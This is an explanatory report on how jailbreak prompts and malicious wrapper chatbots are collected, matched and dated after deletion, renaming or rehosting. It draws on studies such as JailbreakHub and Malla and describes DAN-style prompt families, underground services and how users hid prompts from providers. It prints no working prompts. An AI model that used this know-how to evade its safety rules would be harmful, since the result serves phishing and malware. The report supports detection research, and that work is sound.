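# Tracking jailbreak prompts and wrapper tools that are deleted, renamed or moved

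## What jailbreak prompts and wrappers are, and how they drop out of sight

A jailbreak prompt is a text written to make a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer requests that it is supposed to refuse under its safety rules. Such prompts have circulated on public forums since December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Some people have built programs and chatbots around them, so that visitors or paying customers never have to handle the prompt themselves. Many of these items are no longer where they first appeared, because authors delete their posts, forums ban whole communities, and sellers rename their products. Strangers also copy what they find to other sites. Anyone who later wants to know what existed on a given date, or whether two finds are the same thing, has to work from the traces that remain. This problem applies to prompts, program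 code, hosted chatbots and sales listings, all of which this report calls "artifacts".

### Prompts, payloads and wrappers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by a system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a malicious prompt into the exploit, which is the jailbreak prompt proper, and the payload, which is the harmful request that a user combines with it. A reusable jailbreak prompt should work with any payload, and may have a blank where the payload goes. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation are reusable, since a prompt written for one request is of little use to anybody else.

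The division between jailbreak prompt and payload matters for counting, because one prompt with ten payloads makes ten different messages, and a collector who stores whole messages will record ten items instead of one. It also matters for judging whether a prompt works. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent eight models the same 264 hazardous requests, first plainly and then transformed with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Since the models gave some unsafe responses without any jailbreak, an unsafe response to a jailbreak prompt does not by itself show that the prompt produced it.

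A system prompt is the set of instructions an application gives a model before the user's first message. NIST gives the example of instructing a model to act as a helpful financial assistant who answers concisely. System prompts are an ordinary part of most chatbots, as are wrappers, which are programs that pass users' messages to an existing model.

Harbour Cook is an invented example of a wrapper. Its developer writes a system prompt that tells the model to answer as a ship's cook and to talk only about recipes. When a visitor asks what to do with two leeks, the program puts the system prompt in front of the question, sends both to a model run by a large company, called the backend model, and shows the reply under the name Harbour Cook. Harbour Cook has no language model of its own, and its developer could switch to another company's model overnight without changing anything the visitor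 sees, except perhaps the quality of the replies.

These wrappers are built like Harbour Cook, often with a jailbreak prompt in place of the recipe instructions. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied wrappers that sellers advertised on underground markets for writing malicious code and phishing emails. The seller takes a public model, or one without safety filtering, puts it behind a website or on a chatbot-hosting platform, and charges for access. To find the backend models, Lin and colleagues read the source code where they had it, watched the network traffic of wrappers that ran on websites, and parsed the hosting pages of the rest. These checks were inconclusive for three of the services. For one of the three, the name of a backend model appeared in the service's own chat window, but that is little more than the seller's claim.

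### Deletion, renaming and rehosting

Deletion removes the public copy. An author can delete a post or let a website lapse, a platform can remove a post or close the account behind it, and a court can order a host to take a site down. A model provider, the company that runs the backend model, can also disable a wrapper less visibly by cutting off its access to the model. Harbour Cook's page would still load and show its name and an empty text box, but visitors would get no answers.

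When a page disappears, so do its text, its date, the author's account name, and other users' votes and comments. They survive only if someone kept a copy, and the owner of the original often has no say in that. According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, withdrawing a person's access to a private code repository deletes that person's forks, which are copies that include the original's history. Copies on the person's own computer remain.

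Renaming leaves the text intact and can leave everything else but the label unchanged, but it breaks the connection to what people wrote earlier. If Harbour Cook becomes Galley Cook, a search for the old name finds reviews and complaints about a chatbot that seems not to exist. Usually the author does the renaming, though a platform may require a new name after a complaint, and a court may forbid the old one. A model provider can also rename the backend model, so that an old description of the wrapper no longer matches anything on the provider's list. A new seller may also adopt a name that is already notorious, as several did with WormGPT.

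Rehosting means posting an artifact again on another site or under another account. The author may do this after a ban, but so may a fan, reseller or archivist. Platforms, model providers and courts seldom rehost anything themselves, but they prompt others to do so by removing the original. The text normally survives, but the new page shows the date of the repost and the reposter's name. The votes and comments stay on the old page, if it still exists. A collector who finds only the copy will date the prompt too late and credit the wrong account.

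Prompts are often deleted, renamed and moved in quick succession. For example, a moderator might remove a prompt, and its author might post it the next day on another forum under a new title. The collector then finds the prompt missing from the first forum and what looks like a new prompt on the second.

Evidence that a prompt worked is easier to lose than the prompt itself, because it depends on a model that somebody else controls. JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreak prompts in 2023, let logged-in users vote on whether a prompt worked, and Piet and colleagues treat the balance of those votes as a sign of the prompt's success over time. A copy of the prompt on another site lacks those votes, and testing it again is a poor substitute. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 71% of the prompts it tested had a success rate below one in ten on the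 version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023. A later reader can learn very little from that result about how well those prompts worked in the spring.

Sometimes the model is no longer available to test. In a study unrelated to jailbreaks, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) asked eight hosted models to describe the structure of ordinary prompts, and the provider withdrew four of the models within ten weeks. Nobody can now run the study as Sarkar designed it. Nor could Sarkar prove which model had answered, because a request is sent to a model name and the provider may change the model behind that name. Much of the analysis survived because Sarkar had saved 293 of the models' raw outputs. The equivalent record for a jailbreak prompt would be its text, the payload, the response, the date and the model's stated version, but a forum post rarely has all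 of these.

### How much of the web goes missing

Ordinary web pages disappear in large numbers too. In *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) found that 38% of the pages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. For the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), Sawood Alam searched the Wayback Machine, the Archive's public collection of snapshots (dated copies of web pages), for the 5.4 million addresses that the same team had sampled from 2013 to 2023. About a quarter of the addresses were dead. The Wayback Machine had copies of more than half of these, so about one address in ten was dead and had no copy there. Another 18% of the sample was still online but had no copy in the Wayback Machine; Alam calls such pages endangered.

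This figure does not measure how quickly jailbreak artifacts disappear. The sample consists of general web pages, news, government pages and references from Wikipedia. Few of those have a moderator or a court trying to remove them, but few have enthusiasts who copy them as fast as they go down. The method would also miss a typical forum deletion, because Alam relied on the server's status code, which would count a page as alive if it loaded normally with the prompt gone.

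Web archives may also capture less of this material than they once did. In August 2025 Jay Peters reported in The Verge, in a story that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, that Reddit would start to block the Wayback Machine from post pages, comments and user profiles, leaving only the homepage open to it. If a post is deleted after such a block, the Wayback Machine will have a copy only if it saved the post before the block.

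Hosted chatbots also disappear, and an archived page shows at best what a chatbot looked like. Custom GPTs are chatbots that ChatGPT users set up with their own instructions. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) counts 1,813 custom GPTs that were inaccessible or absent from OpenAI's store. The count doesn't show how many of them, if any, carried a jailbreak prompt.

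### Four senses of "the same"

When a prompt or wrapper disappears from one place and a similar one appears elsewhere, the natural question is whether they are the same. "The same" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Sense | What it means | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every character matches | Equal content hashes |
| Edited copy | Somebody made one text by changing the other | High edit-distance similarity, and dates that show which came first |
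| Same service | One running wrapper has two names or addresses | Customer accounts, stored chats or subscriptions that carry over |
| Same operator | One person or group runs both | Payment and registration records, or an admission |

A content hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same code, and a single added space changes it. Edit-distance similarity is more forgiving. It is a score from 0 to 1 that depends on how many single-character changes turn one text into the other:

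similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer text)

Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, used this score on chatbots, nearly all of them ordinary, from six public stores. They set the threshold at 0.95, which allows about 25 changes in a text of 500 characters. Among 785,129 chatbots, they found 1,058 whose instructions were identical to another's. Among the 42,544 whose instructions were long enough for the similarity test, 1,637 were near-copies. A thoroughly reworded prompt can keep its whole meaning and still score below the threshold.

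Two wrappers can be the same in one sense without being the same in another. Suppose a researcher finds Galley Cook on a second store, and its system prompt has the same content hash as Harbour Cook's. The prompts are identical, but a stranger may have copied the text and connected it to a different backend model, in which case there are two services and two operators. Suppose instead that Harbour Cook's developer rewrites the whole system prompt. A similarity test would detect no relation between the old and new versions, yet customers log in to the same service as before. If the developer then sells it, the service continues under a new operator.

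Real cases are just as hard to judge. Xie and colleagues found two chatbots with nearly identical instructions on different creators' accounts, one with about 13 million conversations and the other with about 4 million. Copying is the likely explanation, although two accounts can belong to one person. Shared names are even weaker evidence. The name "Prompt Engineer" appeared 214 times in their data, and they warn that many developers choose names casually and pick the same one by accident. A shared backend model is the weakest evidence. Lin and colleagues traced two differently named underground wrappers to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was also answering a very large number of harmless questions at the time.

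### Who needs the record

People who build detectors, the programs that try to recognise jailbreak prompts before a model answers them, need dates above all. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and did not update it. Over nine months, as new prompts appeared, its false negative rate, the share of jailbreak prompts it missed, rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Such a test works only if the prompts are dated correctly. If an old prompt carried the date it was rehosted, it would count as new, and the detector would look better at handling new prompts than it is.

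A platform moderator mostly wants to know whether a new upload is something the platform has already removed. Content hashes catch only exact reposts. Similarity scores also catch edited copies, but not every copy is abusive. Xie and colleagues inspected 370 of the copied chatbots by hand and found that only 18 broke the usage rules.

Investigators have to connect a prompt or wrapper to a person and a period, so the account name, payment trail and dates may matter more to them than the prompt's wording. Text similarity can give them a lead, but it cannot show who was running a wrapper on the day a victim received a phishing email.

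Researchers who want to repeat a result need the exact prompt, the payload, the model's version and the original responses, but a complete public record would conflict with public safety. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts because publication would make misuse easier and let developers train their models on the test. They keep the prompts, timestamps, system identifiers, outputs and scoring records for authorised auditors and researchers. Outsiders can read the scores but have to ask for access to check them.

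## The first census of forum prompts, 2022–2023

Shen and colleagues built the first large collection of jailbreak prompts for a project called JailbreakHub. They gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release. The prompts came from 14 sources on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. About 9% of the prompts (1,405) were jailbreak prompts, shared by 803 user accounts. Earlier studies had mostly used fewer than 100 prompts from a single source, or prompts that a program had generated.

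Shen and colleagues also grouped the jailbreak prompts into families by wording, then used these to estimate how long prompts last and how they spread. The counts are fairly reliable, but the estimates need more caution because they depend on how the researchers linked texts and on what each source preserved.

### Finding the prompts

| Platform | Sources | How the researchers picked out jailbreak prompts | Jailbreak prompts |
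|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 forums | Posters' own labels, or every post in the forum devoted to jailbreaks | 425 |
| Discord | 6 servers | Posters' tags in channels that collect prompts | 469 |
| Websites | AIPRM, FlowGPT, JailbreakChat | A keyword on AIPRM, a user's tag on FlowGPT, everything on JailbreakChat | 509 |
| Public datasets | 2 | Reading by two of the researchers | 2 |

On Reddit, Shen and colleagues looked for the forums with the most posts about ChatGPT and chose three. Very few of the posts contained a jailbreak prompt. The largest forum, which covers ChatGPT in general, supplied only 176 jailbreak prompts from 163,549 posts, while the forum devoted to jailbreaks supplied 225 from 1,602 posts. In the two general forums, the researchers considered only posts whose authors had attached a label such as "Jailbreak". A program then searched for the layout in which members usually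 shared prompts, and two of the researchers independently reviewed everything it extracted.

This procedure misses prompts that people posted under another label. It also misses prompts in replies, because the Reddit data contains only opening posts. The jailbreak prompts from the general ChatGPT forum begin only in February 2023, although people were sharing jailbreaks within weeks of the chatbot's release. Perhaps members posted the first jailbreaks elsewhere, or before anybody used the label.

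Discord is made up of servers, which people join by invitation. Shen and colleagues searched a public directory of servers for "ChatGPT", inspected the 20 results with the most members, and found six servers with channels for collecting prompts. They took every post in those channels up to 25 December 2023. Their search missed small or unlisted servers, which are the most likely places to find prompts that people wanted to hide from model providers.

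A text mostly counted as a jailbreak prompt because somebody on the platform had called it one. To check these labels, three people independently classified a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 regular ones. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.925, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. People can evidently recognise a jailbreak prompt when they read one, but the statistic compares the three readers only with one another, so it doesn't give an error rate for the users' labels.

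The 1,405 prompts may also not all be different. Shen and colleagues label the total as unique, yet the counts for the 14 sources add up to exactly 1,405. The source counts for accounts that shared jailbreaks add up to 838, more than the stated total of 803, which suggests that the researchers merged accounts active in several places. If they did not merge prompts in the same way, they counted a text that appeared on both Reddit and Discord twice. It is safest to treat 1,405 as the number of prompts found across the sources, some of which may have the same text.

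### Recovering Reddit posts from archives

Collecting a full year of Reddit posts requires an archive. *PETLP* (2025), a paper on handling social media data, describes a June 2023 test in which Reddit's API returned few posts older than about six months. Shen and colleagues therefore took their posts from Pushshift, an independent archive, until March 2023, and from another, Arctic Shift, after that.

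Pushshift began collecting Reddit data in 2015. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) reports that it held about 652 million posts and 5.6 billion comments by April 2019. Its programs copy new material continuously and store the text, account name and score of each post. They also record when the user created the post and when Pushshift retrieved it, so a collector who finds a prompt there years later still has its original date. The archived copy remains even if the author deletes the post from Reddit.

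No one has measured how many of the JailbreakHub posts had already gone from Reddit, but figures for other forums suggest the number could be large. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023) reports that users had deleted about 20% of posts in several technology forums and about 48% in three popular advice forums. Moderators had removed 38% of the technology posts, and a post can be counted in both figures. Most deletions came within the first day or week. People who post jailbreak prompts have different reasons to delete them than people who ask for marriage advice. Still, if even a fifth of them did so, a search of the live forums at the end of 2023 would have missed a substantial share of the year's prompts.

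The Pushshift archive also has gaps. Reagle notes that Pushshift often copied a post within 24 hours, so a prompt that its author deleted after an hour could be missing. Other losses seem to be small. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, cites an estimate that 0.65% of posts from January 2006 to February 2016 were missing from an early collection. That estimate is based on gaps in Reddit's numbering of posts, so it would not count a numbered post whose text was already gone when it was collected.

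The change of archive in March 2023 came during a busy period for jailbreak prompts. Pushshift closed to the public that year and later reopened only to forum moderators (Baker and Kadiyala, 2026, *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit*). Arctic Shift mirrors Pushshift's data, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of health communities that used Arctic Shift for posts up to December 2025. If the two archives differed in speed or coverage, the monthly count of prompts could rise or fall in spring 2023 without any change in what people posted.

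Repeating the collection might also yield fewer prompts. Arctic Shift, like Pushshift, accepts requests to remove data, so some authors may have withdrawn posts that Shen and colleagues were able to read. Removed posts can remain available elsewhere, however. Reagle describes a short-lived service, built on old Pushshift files, that still offered posts Pushshift had since removed.

### From 1,405 texts to 131 families

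Shen and colleagues compared prompts by edit-distance similarity, because people change jailbreak prompts as they pass them on and a search for identical texts would have missed some copies. For example, turning "kitten" into "sitting" takes three changes: replacing the k with an s, replacing the e with an i, and adding a g. The longer word has seven letters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57.

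That calculation uses the formula given earlier, which divides by the length of the longer text. The JailbreakHub appendix on grouping names the measure but gives no formula. Another common version counts each replacement as two changes and divides by the combined length of both texts. For "kitten" and "sitting" it gives 1 − 5/13, or about 0.62. Both scores are above the 0.5 that Shen and colleagues required, but a pair of texts nearer that threshold could pass under only one of the formulas. Anyone reproducing the families exactly would need the project's code as well as the paper.

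The researchers compared all 986,310 pairs of the 1,405 jailbreak prompts and linked two prompts if their similarity was greater than 0.5. Only about 4,500 pairs (0.457%) met this threshold. In the resulting network, each prompt is a point and each link between two prompts is weighted by their similarity score.

They then divided the network into families with the Louvain method, a standard way of finding clusters. It starts with every prompt in its own group and moves prompts one at a time into a neighbouring group if the move raises modularity. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if the links were random. When no single move raises modularity further, the method treats each group as one point and repeats the process.

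Of the four methods Shen and colleagues tried, Louvain had the highest modularity (0.851) and produced 131 families. The others produced 127, 130 and 140, so the choice of method made little difference to the number. The threshold of 0.5 probably matters more. The researchers chose it after looking at the distribution of scores, and did not test it on pairs of prompts whose history they knew.

A threshold of 0.5 allows about ten times as many changes as the 0.95 that Xie and colleagues used for chatbot instructions. A low threshold helps catch heavily edited variants, but it can also put prompts with little in common into the same family.

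The loss of one prompt can split a family, as three very short texts show. AAAAA and AAABB differ in two of their five letters and score 0.6, as do AAABB and ABBBB. AAAAA and ABBBB differ in four letters and score 0.2, far too low for a link. Louvain still puts all three in one family because AAABB is linked to both of the others. If a moderator had deleted AAABB before anyone archived it, the same method would not have connected the other two.

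Such chains seem common in the larger JailbreakHub families. For the 11 largest, Shen and colleagues report the average closeness, which measures how few steps separate each member from the others. If they counted steps in the usual way, a value of 1 means that every prompt links directly to every other. The three-text chain has an average closeness of 0.78, and eight of the 11 families score lower. The lowest value is 0.463, which implies that a typical pair in that family is about two links apart, so it would be hard to justify calling all its members variants of one prompt.

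The method can also miss a plain copy if the two texts differ greatly in length. If someone pastes a 400-character prompt, unaltered, into a new prompt that totals 1,000 characters, the other 600 count as changes, so the similarity is 0.4 and the two prompts get no direct link. In the data, prompts in the family that Shen and colleagues call "Basic" average 426 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while those in the more elaborate "Advanced" family average 934. A typical "Basic" prompt could therefore be copied whole into a typical "Advanced" one and the pair would still score below 0.5.

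A high similarity score doesn't prove that one author copied the other. Both may have started from a third text that the collection lacks, or one person may have posted both versions. Dates can rule out some explanations, because a prompt can't be copied before it exists. But the dates in JailbreakHub are posting dates, and the earliest post found in its 14 sources may not be the earliest anywhere. Shen and colleagues illustrate each large family with the member closest to all the others. This is a sensible way to choose an example, but the most typical prompt may be a late one.

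### How long the families lasted

According to Shen and colleagues, 90.84% of families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families lasted 42 days, and two accounts shared them across two sources. The larger families lasted 208 days on average, and 24 accounts shared them across seven sources.

These figures are slightly inconsistent. If 90.84% of 131 families were small, then 119 were small and 12 were large, but the paper's table of large families lists 11. The lifespans in the table average 211 days, which also suggests that the figure of 208 includes a twelfth family. The discrepancy hardly affects the findings, but it would matter to someone repeating the analysis.

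A family's lifespan here is the time between the first and last dated posts of its members. It does not measure how long any prompt stayed online. If someone posted a prompt in March and no variants appeared, the family's lifespan would be zero days, even if the page stayed up for years. A family could also last nine months although moderators removed each of its prompts within a day, as long as an archive had copied them and people kept posting new ones. Shen and colleagues separately report how long an individual prompt stayed online: the earliest of five especially effective prompts had been up for more than 240 days.

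The end of data collection also makes the end of some lifespans uncertain. Three of the 11 listed families had their last post in December 2023, the month collection ended, and may have continued into 2024. The Reddit data stops on 30 November, so a family still active only on Reddit would appear to have ended by then.

The gap between 42 and 208 days also exists partly because families with more prompts tend to span more time, even if their prompts are no more durable. If people posted prompts at random times over a year, two prompts would be about four months apart on average, and nine would span more than nine months.

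Shen and colleagues suggest that some families last because people pass on the prompts that work, which produces more variants. Their tests only weakly support this. On the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, prompts from the 11 large families obtained answers to forbidden questions 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a sample of 129 prompts from the remaining families and 41% without any jailbreak prompt. Sixteen of the 129 succeeded more than 95% of the time, yet their families had stayed small. Luck, timing and the size of the forum may have mattered as much as effectiveness.

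The end of the "Basic" family is similarly hard to explain. It contained the original DAN prompt (short for "do anything now") and its close variants, and its last post dates from 11 October 2023. Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's countermeasures may have ended it. In their tests, however, the large families still succeeded 67.1% of the time on the June version of the model. The rate fell to 10.3% only on the 6 November version, which came too late to explain a last post in October. OpenAI may have changed the public chatbot earlier, or users may have moved on to something newer.

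### How the prompts moved between platforms

In 2023, jailbreak prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord before spreading to other platforms. The first "Basic" prompt in the collection appeared on a prompt-sharing subreddit on 8 January, and variants reached other subreddits or Discord on 9 February. Prompts generally reached websites last, an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

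This lag is a rough measure. It runs from the first appearance of any member of a family on a forum to the first appearance of any member on a website, and those two may be quite different texts at opposite ends of a chain. The lag also depends on when the website started. The JailbreakChat prompts date from February 2023 onwards, so the site could not have had an early copy of a January prompt.

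Families that began on Discord spread more slowly. One that Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy" took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In Discord discussions around such prompts, the researchers found users asking others not to post them on public platforms, because they feared detection. These requests are better evidence that users deliberately withheld prompts than the delay alone, which could also have come from a lack of interest. A prompt's first public date may therefore be months later than its first use. A collector who watched only Reddit would have dated "Anarchy" almost five months late.

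Between December 2022 and August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied at least 62% of new jailbreak prompts. From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% in each remaining month. Shen and colleagues attribute the change to the rise of sites such as FlowGPT, where users had begun to offer a jailbreak prompt and a model together as a ready-made service. Two of the large families appeared only on FlowGPT.

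The change looks real, but the choice of sources makes it look somewhat larger than it was. Shen and colleagues chose the six Discord servers in advance, and one yielded no prompts after April 2023 and two others none after September. If their members had moved to new servers, the collection would not include what they posted there. The December figure includes no Reddit posts. FlowGPT also gave each prompt its own entry and a user's tag, which made its prompts much easier to find than those in a forum thread.

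Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 632 (nearly 79%) did so only once. Another 28 accounts shared prompts over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific, a Discord account, refined and posted 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days, adapting them to newer models. Judged by wording alone, a family of prompts developed by one person would look much like one that many people had copied from each other. Account names help to tell the two apart, although one person can have several accounts.

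### Later ways of matching prompts

More recent work offers other ways to decide that two prompts belong together, although most of it had a different purpose. Piet and colleagues combined prompts from JailbreakHub and JailbreakChat in one dataset and looked for duplicates by comparing only the first 150 characters. If those matched, they treated the JailbreakHub entry as an instance of the JailbreakChat prompt, and they dropped 18 entries whose dates were inconsistent with that. This method is quick and still finds a match when text has been added at the end. However, it misses a match when a prompt has a new opening sentence, and it matches two prompts that share a stock opening however much they differ afterwards.

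Near-duplicate detection compares short runs of words instead of single characters. For example, "send the blue form today" and "send the blue form tomorrow" each contain three runs of three words, and two of those runs appear in both. The sentences therefore share two of four distinct runs, which gives a score of 0.5, known as the Jaccard similarity. MinHash estimates this score from a short summary of each text, so a computer can search for likely matches without comparing every pair. Comparing all 15,140 JailbreakHub prompts with one another would take about 115 million comparisons, and collections of chatbot conversations are far larger.

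MinHash flags many more prompts as duplicates than exact matching does. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared the two on 13,197 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Exact matching flagged 5.81% as duplicates, and MinHash flagged 31.32% even with a strict threshold of 0.9. These were ordinary users' prompts, and no one knows how many of the extra matches were true copies.

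Measuring containment as well as the Jaccard score could help detect a prompt pasted inside a longer one. Containment is the share of one text's runs of words that also occur in the other, so a prompt pasted whole scores close to 1 however long the other text is. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, used both measures in near-duplicate detection to check whether its texts also occurred in another training set. *INFUSER* also acknowledges that its settings are insensitive to paraphrase. Rewriting every sentence of a prompt leaves few runs of words intact.

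Shared templates cause the opposite error by making distinct prompts look like duplicates. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which assembled prompts for training image generators, avoided MinHash because that method can discard prompts that share phrasing but differ in meaning. Jailbreak prompts are prone to this too, since the same template may carry different payloads.

The number of near-copies is also a poor guide to how many people took part. In *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), 66.8% of about 2.5 million image prompts had a near-duplicate, even after the researchers had removed exact duplicates. Users who habitually repeated themselves contributed over 77% of these near-duplicates. If jailbreak authors work the same way, many links in a family join successive drafts by one person.

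Researchers use embeddings to match texts by meaning rather than wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two texts count as a match if they have high cosine similarity, which measures how closely their lists point in the same direction. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) applies both kinds of matching to AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Few of the requests shared a run of 13 words with the comparison texts, but about 15% had a close match by embedding. AdvBench consists of payloads, which are usually single sentences, so the rate for long jailbreak prompts could be quite different.

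Translation is a harder test because it changes nearly every character and would remove almost any link in the JailbreakHub network. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) assembled 13,811 unsafe English prompts and tested whether embeddings could match new prompts to them when the new prompts were translated into Russian, Chinese or Arabic. They set the threshold to wrongly flag at most about 1% of harmless prompts. On a test set made up largely of familiar jailbreak templates, the system caught 91.9% of the unsafe prompts in English and between 78.5% and 87.7% in translation. On a more varied set, it caught only 3.3% in English and no more than 6.4% in translation. The English result was just as poor, so the variety of the prompts was a bigger obstacle than the language.

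Alanova and colleagues were detecting unsafe prompts, which is easier than assigning each one to a family. A detector succeeds if it places a translated prompt near any unsafe prompt in the collection, but tracing the prompt's history requires placing it near its own ancestor. High detection scores can therefore be a misleading guide to how well a method traces prompts. The classifiers in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) used embeddings to reach about 94% and 95% accuracy on two datasets, but a classifier may put two unrelated jailbreak prompts in the same class and be right both times.

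Similar meaning is also poor evidence that one prompt derives from another when many people have the same idea. Shen and colleagues computed embeddings for their whole collection and found most jailbreak prompts close to regular prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. Two people could write role-playing prompts independently, and the embeddings would still be similar. Edit distance is less likely to link such prompts, because independent authors seldom choose the same words for several hundred characters.

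The risk of chance matches grows with the size of the collection. At a looser threshold, Alanova and colleagues' system wrongly flagged 63% of harmless English prompts in one test set when it used a quarter of the reference prompts, and 80% when it used all of them. Similarly, if an archive of jailbreak prompts grew every month while its threshold stayed the same, more and more new prompts would be wrongly matched to older ones. A collector can reduce the problem by using embeddings only to suggest candidate pairs, and then checking the wording, dates and accounts of each pair. Doing this for 1,405 prompts is slow, and the checks are only as good as the dates and account names that the archives have kept.

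## Prompts packaged as services, 2023–2024

Anyone who finds a jailbreak prompt on a forum has to copy it into a chatbot, add a payload and try again if the model refuses. During 2023, wrappers automated these steps. The platforms Poe and FlowGPT let users attach a prompt to a model and publish the pair as a chatbot that strangers could use immediately. On underground markets, sellers charged between $0.78 for 50 messages and $199 a month for similar wrappers.

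Packaging a prompt as a hosted chatbot gives people tracking it a name, a description and an owner to record. FlowGPT also shows the chatbot's creation date and how often people have used it. However, the owner can hide the prompt, or replace it without changing the page visitors see. The main record of these early wrappers is *Malla*, which Lin and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2024. They collected wrappers in 2023 and checked in March 2024 which ones were still available.

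### Finding the wrappers

Lin and colleagues searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for paid services, using 145 keywords related to language models. The search returned 13,353 listings dated between 30 November 2022 and 12 October 2023. The researchers used GPT-4 to make a first selection, then checked the text and images of the remaining listings. Only 25 listings advertised a wrapper for criminal use, and they named 14 services. The first listing dates from 12 April 2023, and the number rose from two to 12 during July and August.

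These 25 listings came from only 11 sellers, one of whom had posted 11 of them across two marketplaces. (The paper gives an average of 1.27 listings per seller, but that is the number of services divided by the number of sellers. The average for listings is 2.27.)

The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by purchase. One seller grew suspicious when they asked what the product could do, and refused to sell. Three others, including the seller of WormGPT, took payment in cryptocurrency and delivered nothing. The study shows that the five services the researchers never obtained were advertised, but not that they worked.

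The researchers searched Poe and FlowGPT for free chatbots, using 73 keywords from the underground listings, and found 749. A text classifier flagged 571 of them as suspicious. The researchers then asked each of these for malicious code, phishing emails and scam web pages, sending every request three times. They kept a chatbot if at least one response was usable, meaning the code compiled, the email was readable or a browser could display the page. This left 125 chatbots on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT.

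One usable response in three is a generous standard. GPT-3.5 was the backend model for 174 of the 198 chatbots, and it may have answered some of the requests without any jailbreak prompt. The study therefore shows that 198 chatbots could help a criminal, but not that all 198 had working jailbreak prompts.

The sample also lacks any chatbot that disappeared before the researchers searched. According to FlowGPT's creation dates, the first of its 73 chatbots appeared on 27 February 2023, and the number grew fastest in April and September. But older chatbots had more time to disappear, so a count made in the autumn probably understates how many existed in the spring. Poe does not show creation dates.

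Repeated visits reduce this problem. Xinyue Shen, who led the JailbreakHub project, later led *GPTRACKER* (2025), a study of custom GPTs in OpenAI's store. *GPTRACKER* searched the store every two weeks from 26 March to 23 October 2024, using 10,000 common English words. If a custom GPT dropped out of the search results, a program visited its page to check whether it still existed. The study collected 755,297 custom GPTs and judged that 2,051 broke OpenAI's rules. Many of these had nothing to do with jailbreak prompts, such as those that promoted gambling or disguised AI-written text.

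This collection gives a creation date for each custom GPT and an approximate removal date for those that disappeared. Earlier edits are harder to follow because the store shows only the latest update. The collection also lacks the system prompts, since OpenAI sends each one only to the account that built the custom GPT. A builder could therefore replace an ordinary prompt with a jailbreak prompt, and the tracker would record at most that something had changed.

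### What still worked in March 2024

In March 2024, Lin and colleagues found that 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, but only four of the nine services still worked.

| Service | Backend model | Main evidence for the backend model | State in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | None reported | None | Working |
| MakerGPT | None reported | None | Working |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | Hosting page | Working |
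| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Code repository and classifier | Working |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | Source code | Stopped after the model's retirement |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | Source code | Stopped after the model's retirement |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | Seller's claim and classifier | Stopped after the model's retirement |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | Network traffic | Website closed |
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | Network traffic and classifier | Website closed |

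OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 on 4 January 2024 and stopped answering requests sent to them. Retiring a model disables every wrapper that depends on it, harmless or malicious, without any complaint or action by a moderator. A developer can avoid this by switching to another model, as the developer of Harbour Cook could, but the sellers of these three services apparently did not switch. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT had passed customers' requests to the old models without a jailbreak prompt, because those models would answer almost anything. With a newer model, the sellers would probably have needed a jailbreak prompt.

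The four surviving services depended less on any one company's model. CodeGPT, MakerGPT and XXXGPT were built on jailbreak prompts, which people can try on other models, and FreedomGPT used a model that anyone can download. But nine services are too few to establish a general pattern, and BadGPT and EscapeGPT closed even though their backend model, GPT-3.5, was still available.

Model retirement can do little against wrappers built on downloadable models. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 models without effective safety filtering on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found 3,826 of them on five other hosting sites. If Hugging Face removed one of those 3,826 models, a wrapper's developer could get it elsewhere, and anyone who had already downloaded it could keep running it.

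### Separate dates for the advertisement, the service and the prompt

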